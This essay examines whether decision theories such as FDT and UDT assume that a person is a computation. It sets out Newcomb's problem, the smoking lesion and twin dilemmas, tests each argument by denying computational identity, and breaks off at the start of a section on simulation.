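# Does decision theory assume that a person is a computation?

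## The dispute and the theories it concerns

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what the agent believes and wants. Many of its hardest cases involve a predictor who has already foreseen the agent's choice and acted on the forecast. Since about 2009, a group of writers, many of them active on the internet forum LessWrong, have treated the decision in such cases as the output of a computation, which may run both in the agent's head and in the predictor's model of the agent. Some of them speak as if the agent were that computation and so existed wherever it ran. Critics object that this brings in a doubtful theory of personal identity, that is, of what makes someone the same person. They have in mind *computational identity*, the theory that what makes someone you is an abstract computation, whatever runs it. An argument that depends on this theory can be no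 more plausible than the theory itself.

In 2024 a LessWrong user asked the forum for the arguments in favour of computationalism as a theory of identity. The user was already a physicalist, someone who believes that minds are entirely physical, and did not dispute the forum's many arguments against immaterial souls, but said they fall well short of showing that a person is the computation that some part of a brain performs. A commenter replied that the forum had discussed the matter more than the question suggested, and added that its writings on decision theory encourage the computational view. Problems about predictors get readers used to the idea that they may be in a simulation somewhere, and that they roughly control what the simulation does because it works the way they do.

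The questioner accepted the connection but drew the opposite conclusion, that the decision-theory writings deserve less credit if they seem to rely on a computational theory of identity for which nobody has given good grounds. The commenter asked why, and guessed that the problem was a neglect of *indexicality*: writers on the forum tend to give an agent and all its copies a single set of preferences, which makes coordination among them easy, whereas a person may care specially about what happens to *me*, *here* and *now*. This was only a guess, and the commenter added that a lot of decision theory doesn't need indexicality anyway. The questioner's stated objection was different and independent of this one. In the same discussion, the questioner said that a computation belongs to a simplified description of a brain, and that treating it as the person confuses the description with the thing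 described.

Neither of them showed that the decision-theory writings rest on computational identity. The commenter had even said in passing that the reasoning works without assuming that the simulations are conscious, which is evidence against that claim, since a simulation with no experiences is unlikely to be you. But another contributor to the discussion, who was broadly friendly to the computational view, also read some of these theories this way, writing that they get copies to cooperate because they identify an agent with a class of equivalent programs and count all the running copies as one.

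### Newcomb's problem and four ways of choosing

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to the literature in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) gives this version. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may now take only box B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The problem does not specify how she made her prediction. She may have used a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation.

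*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, adds that this holds even when the act is a sign of bad outcomes it does not cause. The value of an act A is U(A) = Σ P(K)·u(A, K), where each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does, P(K) is its probability, and u(A, K) is the value of doing A if K holds. In Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot change what is already in the boxes. Taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they contain, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

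*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had done it. An evidential decision theorist takes only box B, because learning that she had done so would be excellent news about its contents. She needs only a reliable correlation for this, not a view about computations. The usual complaint is that she treats correlations the same way even when acting on them can't improve the outcome. Suppose that smoking does no harm, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. On the standard formulation of EDT, she refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though refusing doesn't change whether she has it. Some refined versions of EDT recommend smoking, but the ones Yudkowsky and Soares mention also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

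*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the rule that you should choose as if you were setting the output of the mathematical function that your decision process computes, wherever it is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly and both add 6288 to 1048, both will show 7336, and it makes no sense to imagine only one of them giving that answer. An agent and an accurate predictor are much like the two calculators. So when the agent imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty, and she takes only box B. The lesion, by contrast, does not compute her decision, so she treats the lesion as fixed and smokes. FDT requires her to reason about what would happen if a function gave an output that may be logically impossible for it to give. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback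 of FDT relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such reasoning.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up richer. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical discussion of their paper, gives the two-boxer's standard reply for a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Whatever the agent sees, taking both boxes gives her $1,000 more than taking one. On this view, the fact that most one-boxers leave with a million shows only that the predictor rewards an irrational habit. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree, arguing that the predictor responds to what the agent will do, however she reaches the decision.

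*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the rule that you should follow the policy that was best by your prior beliefs, whatever you have since observed. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation you might make. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, credits the theory to Wei Dai, who first described it in the post *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, that post did not yet use the name. In the first version, the agent picked an output for the input it had received. Dai later amended the theory so that the agent picks a whole policy at once.

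McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the amended rule. Before looking at any input, the agent calculates the expected utility of every policy f, EU(f) = Σ M(f, E)·U(E). The sum runs over every way E that events might unfold, U(E) is the value of E, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives to E on the supposition that it implements f. The agent finds the policy f\* with the highest expected utility and, when an observation X arrives, returns f\*(X). The observation determines which part of the policy the agent carries out but doesn't change the probabilities it used to judge the policy. This can commit an agent to accepting a loss in the situation it sees for the sake of one it now knows did not occur. Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse such a bargain when the time comes, although, as LessWrong's entry notes, they would have seen the value of agreeing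 to it beforehand. FDT and UDT overlap a good deal, since the formalisation of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also ranges over policies.

### Body, psychology, computation

Philosophers of personal identity ask what kind of thing a person is, and what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Some answers, which have a long history, appeal to the body. The best known of these today is animalism, the claim that we are biological organisms. Madden (2024), in *Personal Identity and the Self*, proposes it as a hypothesis about what our thoughts about ourselves refer to. On this view, you exist for as long as the animal does. The classic challenge is the brain transplant, in which surgeons move your brain into another body and the patient wakes with your memories and plans. Many people judge that you have gone with the brain while the organism has stayed behind. The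 LessWrong questioner of 2024 had some sympathy with the bodily approach, and in another thread attributed the intuition of remaining the same person to the physical continuity of the body.

According to theories of *psychological continuity*, which go back to John Locke, a later person is you if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character link that person to you. Most versions also require a suitable causal history, so your apparent memories have to come from your own experiences. These theories easily account for the brain transplant, but they have difficulty with duplication. If a process copied your mind twice, the two resulting people would have an equal claim to be you, but they could not both be you because they are different people.

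Computational identity is even more abstract. If the computation is what counts, then every physical running of it, or *instance*, is you, including instances that run at the same time or share no history. This is a stronger thesis than *computationalism about mind*, the view that running the right computation is enough for a conscious mind. Someone can believe that a perfect simulation of her brain would be conscious and still regard it as somebody else. Madden also assesses the sceptical position that thoughts about oneself refer to no real entity, before turning to animalism.

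Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts your choice by running an exact simulation of you. These theories describe the simulation differently. An animalist says that you are the organism in front of the boxes and that the simulation is a machine's imitation of it. A psychological theorist may count the simulation as a branch that descends from you, or as a new person with memories copied from yours. Only the computational theory implies that the simulation is straightforwardly you, so that you choose both in the predictor's laboratory and in front of the boxes. But the theories are all compatible with the claim that the simulation and the organism will do the same thing, and the case for one-boxing may require only that claim.

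### How much the founding texts admit to

Dai's 2009 post is explicit about the picture of the world behind it. The reader is to take the place of an AI, "or more specifically, the decision algorithm of an AI", with access to its own source code S and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The reader then considers what follows if S, given X, returns one output rather than another. Some consequences are purely mathematical, since any program that calls S as a subroutine will receive that output, and a program that calls a logically equivalent subroutine will run accordingly. To bring in the physical world, Dai proposes viewing the universe as a program that runs S, or more generally as a mathematical object that contains it. As a default, Dai suggests the Level 4 Multiverse, the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every structure that exists mathematically also exists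 physically. Dai gives modest grounds for this choice, namely that we cannot rule the hypothesis out and that we might in any case have preferences about mathematical structures directly.

Dai's post makes substantial metaphysical claims about the universe, but it doesn't say what makes someone the same person, or claim that a human reader who adopts the algorithm's standpoint is an algorithm. The standpoint is close to literal for an AI, which has source code, but for a human it remains a way of setting up the problem until someone argues for more. Dai also concedes that translating a person's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs is a "major open problem", and the objection from self-regarding preferences arises from this problem.

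Yudkowsky and Soares commit to less. In their account, a functional decision theorist thinks of her *decision process* as an implementation of a mathematical function. This describes something she does and leaves open what she is. They say she has, in effect, a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, and a twin is ordinarily another person. When they discuss two psychological twins who must each cooperate or defect, the agent cooperates because she would be "personally better off" if both did, and she does not count her twin's winnings as her own.

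In a footnote to their 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares profess "agnosticism about the metaphysical status of computations", universals and the like. They write that they describe decision-makers as implementing a logical object only to simplify the exposition, and that they could have said instead that the decision-makers depend on each other. Professing agnosticism is a narrower claim than saying that FDT needs no metaphysics. It leaves open whether a person could be a computation, and they give no argument in the footnote that FDT can do without an answer. FDT also still assumes that two physical systems can count as computing the same function.

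Explanations for a wider audience are bolder. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post, considers a person who wakes up without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. It advises acting as if there were no fact of the matter, then states flatly, "You're all your copies at once." That sentence literally asserts something very like computational identity, but given the advice before it, it may just be a vivid way of telling people to choose one policy for both days.

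Writers disagree over which reading the arguments require. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a thread of brief notes on the same forum, DiGiovanni maintains that people who appeal to algorithms to support one-boxing with transparent boxes are making the substantive claim that it is sensible to regard yourself as an algorithm, over and above your particular physical instance. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* defends the concrete recommendations in a way that avoids this issue. It bases them on something like cooperation with your past self, which its author places outside decision theory. If this defence works, an animalist could accept the recommendations, though she would need to explain why her past self has a claim on her.

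Judging the dispute requires first stating the premise exactly, because "you are a computation" can mean several things, some of them harmless. The next step is to remove the premise from each argument for one-boxing, and from each argument for keeping to an earlier policy, and see what still follows. An argument that still works does not depend on the theory of identity, even if it often mentions copies. If an argument fails without the premise, it matters whether the premise is clear and credible, and whether people who care specially about themselves have reason to act on it. The results show how much less confident a reader should be in each conclusion.

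## Stating the premise: five claims that are easily confused

Someone who says, in an argument about predictors, that you are a computation may mean any of five things:

- Computationalism about mind: running the right computation is enough for a conscious mind.
- Computational identity: what makes someone you is the abstract computation, whatever runs it.
- The *shared-output claim*: deciding settles the output of a function, and with it what every instance of that function does.
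- The *equal-concern claim*: you care, or should care, about what happens to every instance alike.
- The *open-existence claim*: when deciding, you should not take for granted that the situation you see is actual rather than one a predictor is considering.

The critics object to computational identity. People tend to assume the other four claims along with it because all five come naturally to mind in the usual example, where a predictor runs a perfect simulation of you. They are five separate claims: that the simulation is conscious, that it is you, that it will choose as you do, that its fate matters to you, and that for all you know you are inside it. A reasonable person could accept some of them without accepting the rest.

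### Accepting one claim and denying the next

Imagine a woman who accepts computationalism about mind. A company offers to scan her brain, destroy it and run a perfect simulation of it. She refuses because she thinks she would die and a new person with her memories would wake up. She can consistently deny computational identity, since a theory about which things are conscious doesn't determine which of them is her.

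A second woman thinks that every instance of her computation is her, but she denies the shared-output claim. A predictor simulated her last night, and she is now standing in front of the boxes. She believes that she was in the laboratory last night and made a choice there, but that the choice is over and nothing she does today can settle it. We all think this way about our ordinary past. You are the same person who chose your first job, but nothing you decide now settles that choice. So being the same person as someone is not enough to settle what that person does.

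She can even grant that the two choices will match, since a simulation that was accurate gave the output she is about to give. Causal decision theorists grant this too, but they deny that she should treat her decision as *settling* both outputs. Treating it that way also runs into the unsolved problem of how to reason about outputs that a function cannot give. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* examines this problem, which is the same whether the simulation is of her or of a stranger.

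The twin dilemma shows how someone can accept the shared-output claim without the equal-concern claim. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An agent who accepts the shared-output claim thinks both twins will make whichever choice her reasoning leads to, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. Both figures are her own winnings, so the comparison would be the same even if she were indifferent to her twin or disliked her.

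Equal concern is a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on the shared-output claim. Suppose that an agent cares as much about her twin's money as about her own, and follows CDT, so she treats her twin's choice as fixed. If her twin cooperates, the pair receive a total of $2,000,000 if she cooperates too and $1,001,000 if she defects. If her twin defects, they receive $1,001,000 if she cooperates and $2,000 if she defects. She does better by cooperating in both cases. People easily confuse the two claims because either one is enough to justify cooperating here.

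Finally, someone could care about all her instances as a parent cares about all her children and still reject the open-existence claim. She would make sacrifices to help a simulation of herself. But when she faces two transparent boxes, both full, she has no doubt that she is in a room looking at a million dollars, and she sees no reason to choose as though the room might exist only in a predictor's deliberations. She therefore takes both boxes if no other instance gains from her leaving the $1,000.

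### The two calculators

Most of the arguments about predictors rely on the shared-output claim, so it matters whether accepting it commits us to any of the other claims. The example of the two calculators suggests that it doesn't. They must show the same answer to the same sum, but nobody infers that there is only one calculator, or that either of them is conscious or cares about the other. Nobody wonders whether one of them is imaginary, either.

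The calculators don't need a common history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine finding two of them on different sides of the universe, and suggest that humans and aliens might have discovered arithmetic independently. They say that the behaviour of two systems *subjunctively depends* on a function when both systems compute it. This connects the calculators' answers to the same sum, but not their colours. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one instead.

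The disputed part of the claim concerns decisions, which a calculator doesn't make, but the example works equally well with two chess computers, one in Oslo and one in Lima, that run the same deterministic program. If they face the same position, they will select the same move, and the program's evaluation settles the move on both boards. There are still two machines playing two games, and the owner in Oslo may care only about hers. A biologist who thinks that only living tissue can be conscious can accept all of this, and so can an animalist. The shared-output claim therefore entails neither computationalism about mind nor computational identity. It doesn't entail the equal-concern claim, because knowing what two machines will do doesn't determine whose result matters to you. It also doesn't entail the open-existence claim, because both machines plainly exist.

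In the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares explain their theory with the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. If the word "the" appears twice on a page, there are two tokens of a single type. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a causal decision theorist imagines changing the token "my action is *a*", while a functional decision theorist imagines changing the type. This remark is about the agent's action, though it could be misread as saying that the agent herself is a type, which exists wherever her program runs. Two people can produce tokens of the same type of event, such as a sneeze, without being the same person.

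Two other statements of the theory also leave open what a person is, and both treat the decision function as something the agent has. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes FDT agents as considering which output of their decision function would lead to the best outcome. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the slogan "Choose the way you would like all instances of your decision function to behave."

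The shared-output claim has two problems of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor does not literally implement the agent's decision function but has an accurate mental representation of it, so the claim applies to the predictor only if such a representation counts as an instance of the function. A commenter on *Stop Doing Decision Theory Without Metaphysics* also points out that FDT has no account of when two agents are similar enough. Both problems apply equally to animalists and to people who believe in computational identity.

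### Soares on the person and the procedure

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the FDT paper, separates the person from the decision procedure in notes to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about his essay *Can you control the past?* The essay describes how strange it seems that you could write on a whiteboard light-years away because an exact copy of you will write whatever you write. Soares replies that this seems strange only if "you" refers to a single physical instance. He writes, "You are the pattern, not the meat," and he thinks that if two copies in identical rooms have made all the same observations, there is no further fact about which of them is you.

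This is computational identity, at least for exact copies that have not yet diverged, and it goes well beyond the FDT paper's professed agnosticism. But Soares says that cooperation between similar agents does not depend on this identity. It requires several instances of a *decision algorithm*, which is much smaller than a whole mind. He imagines a predictor who cannot tell what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you will take one box. She works out the result of a simple piece of reasoning that you also carry out, without reproducing you in her head.

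Soares therefore denies that he, as a whole person, can control the past. He says that his decision procedure controls the future of each of its instances. One of these instances may have occurred in a predictor's reasoning last week, in which case the contents of box B lie in that instance's future. On this account, box B is full because the algorithm takes one box, and Soares is a person "wrapped around" the algorithm. He compares this to two people with calculators. One checks whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, the other checks whether 1331 is prime, which involves working out whether 7 divides it. It would be odd to say that the second person's longer calculation caused the first person's bet.

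If the procedure is this small, obviously different individuals can share it. Carlsmith says that he identifies with his full self, and that if a squid-like person ten light-years away ran his decision algorithm, he would feel as if he controlled *something else*. Soares answers that neither would control the other, and that their shared algorithm would govern them both. No ordinary theory of personal identity implies that Carlsmith is the squid-like person, and computational identity doesn't imply it either if the relevant computation is a whole mind. But the shared-output claim would still apply to them.

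Carlsmith also asks Soares whether he controls the algorithm's output. Soares says that, in his own case, the algorithm controls him, because he has already settled on a way of deciding. He concedes that this is less true of other people. Someone still wavering over Newcomb's problem brings much more of her personality to it, including her moods and whatever arguments she has just heard, and for her "the algorithm" and "the person" mean nearly the same thing. This concession matters because most people are more like her than like Soares. To forecast her choice, a predictor would have to model a great deal of her. She can reason about what that model will do without saying that it is her, though it is more tempting to say so when the model includes so much of her.

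### DiGiovanni's charge

DiGiovanni began his thread by asking why so many people on LessWrong are confident that an agent should think of her decisions as belonging to an algorithm. He shares the intuition that you should cooperate with an exact copy of yourself but doesn't think it supports this view, because an evidential decision theorist who regards herself as a physical object would also cooperate. She can ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls deciding to cooperate. Wei Dai replied that thinking in terms of algorithms had seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined.

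Another participant defended the algorithmic view as merely the more general one, arguing that algorithms can simulate anything physical, so the physical view is a special case. DiGiovanni responded with his charge that one-boxers ask you to regard yourself as an algorithm. The participant more or less agreed, writing that the substantive part of the view is that your identity is closer to a class of equivalent programs than to one running program. In support, the participant argued that the atoms in a human body can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so an infinite universe would contain exact copies of you. DiGiovanni answered that even a physically identical copy of him is not him. He added that the appeals to algorithms that concern him are about copies with no physical instance at all, although he had met these appeals in private exchanges and knew of no published reference.

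A passage in the FDT paper comes close to what he describes. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent, Fiona, who sees both boxes full. She reasons that her present thoughts are the procedure she runs on seeing a full box, and that this procedure is "(maybe) implemented by my body". If it concludes that she should take both boxes, the predictor has probably left box B empty and Fiona's brain never runs the procedure. So when she considers taking both boxes, she supposes that box B is 99% likely to be empty, even though she can see the money in it.

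The word "maybe" supports DiGiovanni's reading. An organism in front of two boxes can't sensibly wonder whether its thoughts are taking place in a body. But a procedure can exist as an abstract object without any body running it, so Fiona's "maybe" makes literal sense if she *is* the procedure. Soares's distinction between person and procedure doesn't obviously help, because the reasoning no longer seems to involve the person.

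There are at least two other ways to understand her. She might wonder whether she is a conscious simulation that the predictor is running to make the forecast. This requires the simulation to have experiences like hers, which computationalism about mind would allow, but it doesn't require the simulation to be the same person as the woman in the room. A patient who wakes up with amnesia can wonder which patient on the ward she is without thinking that she is all of them. Alternatively, Fiona might have no doubts about where she is. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that FDT recommends taking one box even to an agent who knows for certain that box B is full. They also describe the scenarios an agent imagines while deciding as instruments, like notes on scratch paper, and explicitly not as beliefs. On this reading, Fiona knows that the money is there but compares her options by a rule that disregards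 that fact. She doesn't need to assume computational identity, but she does need a reason to use such a rule. DiGiovanni has shown that one natural way of presenting the argument relies on the premise, but not that every way does.

### Replacing the premise with its denial

These examples suggest a test for any argument in which you are called a computation. We write out the premises and replace computational identity, wherever it appears, with its denial, which is that each instance is a separate individual however alike the instances are. Then we check whether the conclusion still follows, follows only if we add a claim weaker than computational identity, or no longer follows.

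A version of the argument for cooperating with a twin illustrates the test:

1. My twin and I run the same computation.
2. Whoever runs the same computation as me is me.
3. So I am choosing in both rooms, and my choice settles what happens in both.
4. I receive $1,000,000 if we both cooperate and $1,000 if we both defect.
5. So I should cooperate.

If we replace the second line with "My twin is somebody else", the third line no longer follows. But the shared-output claim still gives us the half of it that the argument uses, which is that my choice settles what happens in both rooms. The fourth line is only about my own winnings, so it is unaffected. I should therefore still cooperate. The original argument also needed the shared-output claim, because being the same person as someone doesn't mean that your choice settles theirs, as the example of your first job showed.

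The shared-output claim is weaker than computational identity in that it implies nothing about what a person is. But it does not follow from computational identity, and a reader might find it harder to believe. A causal decision theorist rejects the repaired argument as firmly as the original. The test shows only whether the argument needs the theory of identity.

It is important to replace the line with its denial rather than just delete it, because a reader who already thinks of the twin as herself may otherwise keep assuming it without noticing. The added claim also has to stand on its own. If somebody repairs an argument with the equal-concern claim, but the only reason given for the agent to care about all the instances alike is that they are all her, then the argument still relies on computational identity and the repair has failed.

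An argument *uses* computational identity if computational identity is one of its premises. A conclusion *requires* computational identity if every good argument for that conclusion uses it. For example, mathematicians sometimes prove a theorem using a disputed axiom and later find a proof that avoids it, which shows that the theorem didn't require the axiom.

Newcomb's problem with an opaque box works the same way. Someone who argues for one-boxing because she is the very algorithm the predictor examined is using the premise. But an evidential decision theorist reaches the same conclusion from the predictor's track record. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes another route, which adds to the diagram of the problem a variable for the agent's decision *rule*, separate from the act the rule produces. Changing the rule affects the payoff through both the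 act and the prediction, so an agent who picks the best rule takes one box. According to the paper, so would an agent who follows an updateless version of CDT. Neither the evidential argument nor the one based on rules involves any view about which system in the diagram is the agent.

We can show that an argument uses the premise just by reading the argument. It is much harder to show that a conclusion requires the premise, because we have to rule out every other way of reaching the conclusion or derive the premise from the conclusion. When an argument fails the substitution test, its conclusion loses only the support that this argument gave it.

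## Testing the arguments for taking one box

The evidential argument for taking one box compares expected payoffs. If p is the probability that the predictor has forecast your choice correctly, whichever choice you make, you can expect p × $1,000,000 from taking only box B. If you take both boxes, you get the million only when the predictor has made a mistake, so you can expect (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever p is above 0.5005, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, gives the expected payoffs as $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing when the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she is right only 60% of the time, they are $600,000 and $401,000.

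The words "whichever choice you make" matter because overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose that 60% of people take one box and the predictor forecasts that everyone will. She is right 60% of the time, but box B is always full. Your choice is no evidence of what it contains, so an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes.

This argument passes the substitution test because it has no premise about what you are. If we add that nothing in the predictor's laboratory is you, p and the calculations stay the same. The predictor could be running a simulation, reading your handwriting or consulting a horoscope that happens to work. The argument also doesn't use the shared-output claim or any of the other three claims. An animalist who accepts EDT should take one box, and so should someone who accepts EDT and thinks that no machine could ever be conscious.

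### Is a correlation a reason to act?

Causal decision theorists object to the way the argument uses p. If c is your credence that box B is full, they value one-boxing at c × $1,000,000 and two-boxing at c × $1,000,000 + $1,000, because nothing you do now changes c. Kment also sets out an argument for taking both boxes. If you knew what was in box B, you would take both whatever it was. So you can be sure, without looking, what a better-informed version of you would choose, and it seems sensible to defer to her.

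The smoking lesion problem is meant to show that acting on a correlation leads to absurd results. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. People with the lesion get cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. This gives the same table of probabilities and payoffs as Newcomb's problem, with "smoke" in place of "take both boxes" and "cancer" in place of "box B is empty". An evidential decision theorist who takes one box because its expected value is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for taking both, must refuse to smoke by the same calculation. Causal decision theorists say that refusing is plainly silly because it protects nobody from cancer, and that one-boxing is silly for the same reason.

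The usual reply on behalf of EDT is the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. The lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving they can feel (the tickle). Once a person notices the craving, she already has whatever evidence it provides about the lesion. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't, so her smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, and she has no reason under EDT to abstain.

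This reply also works against the evidential argument for taking one box. If the predictor relied on an inclination that the agent can notice in herself, she can already infer from it what is probably in box B, and her choice gives her no further evidence. So an agent who follows EDT and smokes for this reason also takes both boxes, though she may not always have to. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time even among people who start with the same inclinations and then reason their way to different choices. The agent's choice is then still evidence about box B after she has examined herself, and the evidential argument survives. Whether someone can consistently smoke and take one box on evidential grounds therefore depends on how much the predictor knows that the agent can't find out by introspection.

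Yudkowsky and Soares think the smoking lesion is a bad example, because if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. They prefer a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true then sends her a letter, saying that he sent it if and only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. An evidential decision theorist pays, because if she pays after getting the letter, there must be no termites. But paying has no effect on whether there are termites, and a predictor who knows how she thinks can take $1,000 from her whenever there are none.

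There are also cases that favour EDT, and Kment discusses one, a bet devised by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do. You may raise your arm or keep it down, and the payoff depends on whether the state of the universe yesterday, together with the laws, guaranteed that you would keep it down. If it did, raising your arm pays $10 and keeping it down pays $1. If it didn't, raising your arm costs $1 and keeping it down costs $10. Your act has no effect on yesterday, and raising your arm is better in either case, so under standard CDT you should raise it. But given determinism, you are certain to lose $1 if you raise your arm and to win $1 if you keep it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down, and proposes a theory that follows EDT on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your act, and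 CDT on the assumption that they don't.

The termite case is a good reason to doubt EDT, and Ahmed's bet is a good reason to doubt that only causation matters. Neither case involves a copy of anyone. A reader who rejects EDT because of the termite case should give less weight to its argument for one-boxing, whatever she thinks about personal identity.

### Choosing the output of a function

FDT is an attempt to get the million without refusing to smoke or paying for the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares write its rule as:

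FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P is the agent's probabilities, G is a diagram of what depends on what, x is what she has observed, V is the value of the outcome and E is an expected value. The word "do" stands for an *intervention*, in which she sets one variable directly, recalculates everything downstream of it in the diagram, and leaves everything else unchanged. On the left, "FDT" is the act she ends up with. On the right, it is a variable in her model of the world that represents an output she hasn't worked out yet. In the same notation, CDT maximises E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x), where ACT is her physical act and OBS is her observation.

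When box B is opaque, Fiona applies the rule as follows:

1. She draws a diagram with a variable for the output of her decision function. Arrows lead from it to her act and to the predictor's forecast. Another arrow leads from the forecast to box B, and the payoff depends on box B and her act.
2. She sets the output to "one box". Her act changes to one-boxing, and the forecast matches it with a probability of 99%. Box B is therefore 99% likely to be full, and the expected value is $990,000.
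3. She goes back and sets the output to "both boxes". Box B is now only 1% likely to be full, and the expected value is $11,000.
4. She takes one box because $990,000 is more than $11,000.

A causal decision theorist intervenes further down the diagram, on the act. No arrow leads from the act to the forecast, so the probability that box B is full does not change.

Fiona's figures are the same as the evidential ones, but she doesn't get them from the correlation. In her diagram for the smoking lesion, an arrow leads from her decision function to smoking, but none leads from it to cancer. Changing the output doesn't change her chance of cancer, so she smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares defend treating the two problems differently on grounds that even a causal decision theorist should accept. Before the predictor makes her forecast, a causal decision theorist would gladly sign a binding promise to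 take one box, since signing it would cause box B to be full. But she would see no reason to sign a promise not to smoke, because it wouldn't protect her from cancer. Two problems can therefore have the same table of probabilities and still differ in a way that matters to a decision.

When Fiona has finished this reasoning, she is almost certain that she will take one box and that box B is full. She still doesn't switch to taking both, because considering that option means supposing that her function returns "both boxes", and on that supposition the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left box B empty. She refuses to imagine her act changing while an accurate forecast of it stays the same, but she doesn't believe that a signal travels back in time.

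Here is the argument with its premises written out:

1. My act and the predictor's forecast both depend on the output of one function.
2. Deciding settles that output, and so settles my act and, errors aside, the forecast.
3. I probably receive $1,000,000 if the output is "one box" and $1,000 if it is "both boxes".
4. So I should take one box.

We can add to this list the premise that the predictor's model of me is somebody else, or nobody at all, and the conclusion still follows. The payoffs in the third line are mine alone, as in the twin dilemma. But if we deny the second line, the shared-output claim, the argument fails and we return to the causal decision theorist's position. The predictor's model may be only notes on scratch paper. Nobody thinks Fiona is a page of notes, but she reasons about the notes exactly as she would about a simulation, provided that they track her decision function.

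The main difficulty is supposing that a function returns something it can't return. *On Functional Decision Theory* compares this to a proof by contradiction, in which mathematicians suppose something false and accept whatever follows. If Fiona reasoned like this, she could derive anything from the supposition that her function returns "both boxes", including that box B is empty and that it contains a million. An alternative raised in the same essay is for her to suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes. This is possible, since such agents exist, and a good predictor would have noticed that she was one of them. If this repair works, the argument for one-boxing doesn't need to mention functions or identify anyone with one.

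### Predictors who rely on other signs

Some predictors don't examine your reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay that attacks the theory, imagines one who looks up whether you had a professor who takes both boxes. Your decision function has no influence on who taught you, so Fiona takes both boxes. An evidential decision theorist probably remembers her professors, and if so she also takes both, because she learns nothing new about them from her choice. The theories disagree if the predictor instead relies on a gene that you can't inspect and that people who take both boxes tend to carry. Taking one box is then evidence that you lack the gene, so an evidential decision theorist takes one. Fiona treats the gene like the lesion and takes both.

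The gene also shows that the shared-output claim has to be about more than a correlation between a function and the world. Suppose Fiona asked only what she would expect if she *learned* that her function returns "one box". She would expect not to have the gene, so she would take one box, and by the same reasoning she would refuse to smoke. The essay argues that nobody has found a principled way to separate the dependence FDT needs from mere correlation. It also argues that FDT gives no answer even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares had already replied that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without eliminating it, but they concede that working out what depends on what may be the largest open problem for FDT. That problem is closely related to the question of when two systems run the same computation.

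If we grant that there is a fact of the matter, we can calculate how much dependence FDT needs. Let d be the increase in the probability that box B is full when Fiona changes the output from "both boxes" to "one box". One-boxing gains her d × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so she takes one box when d is above 0.001. Suppose the predictor works through Fiona's reasoning correctly in one case out of a hundred and goes by her age and home town in the rest. Then d is 0.01, and one-boxing is better by $9,000. If the predictor always goes by age and home town, d is zero and Fiona takes both boxes, even if the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT's choice therefore depends on the source of the predictor's accuracy, which can't be learned from her track record.

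### Perhaps you are the simulation

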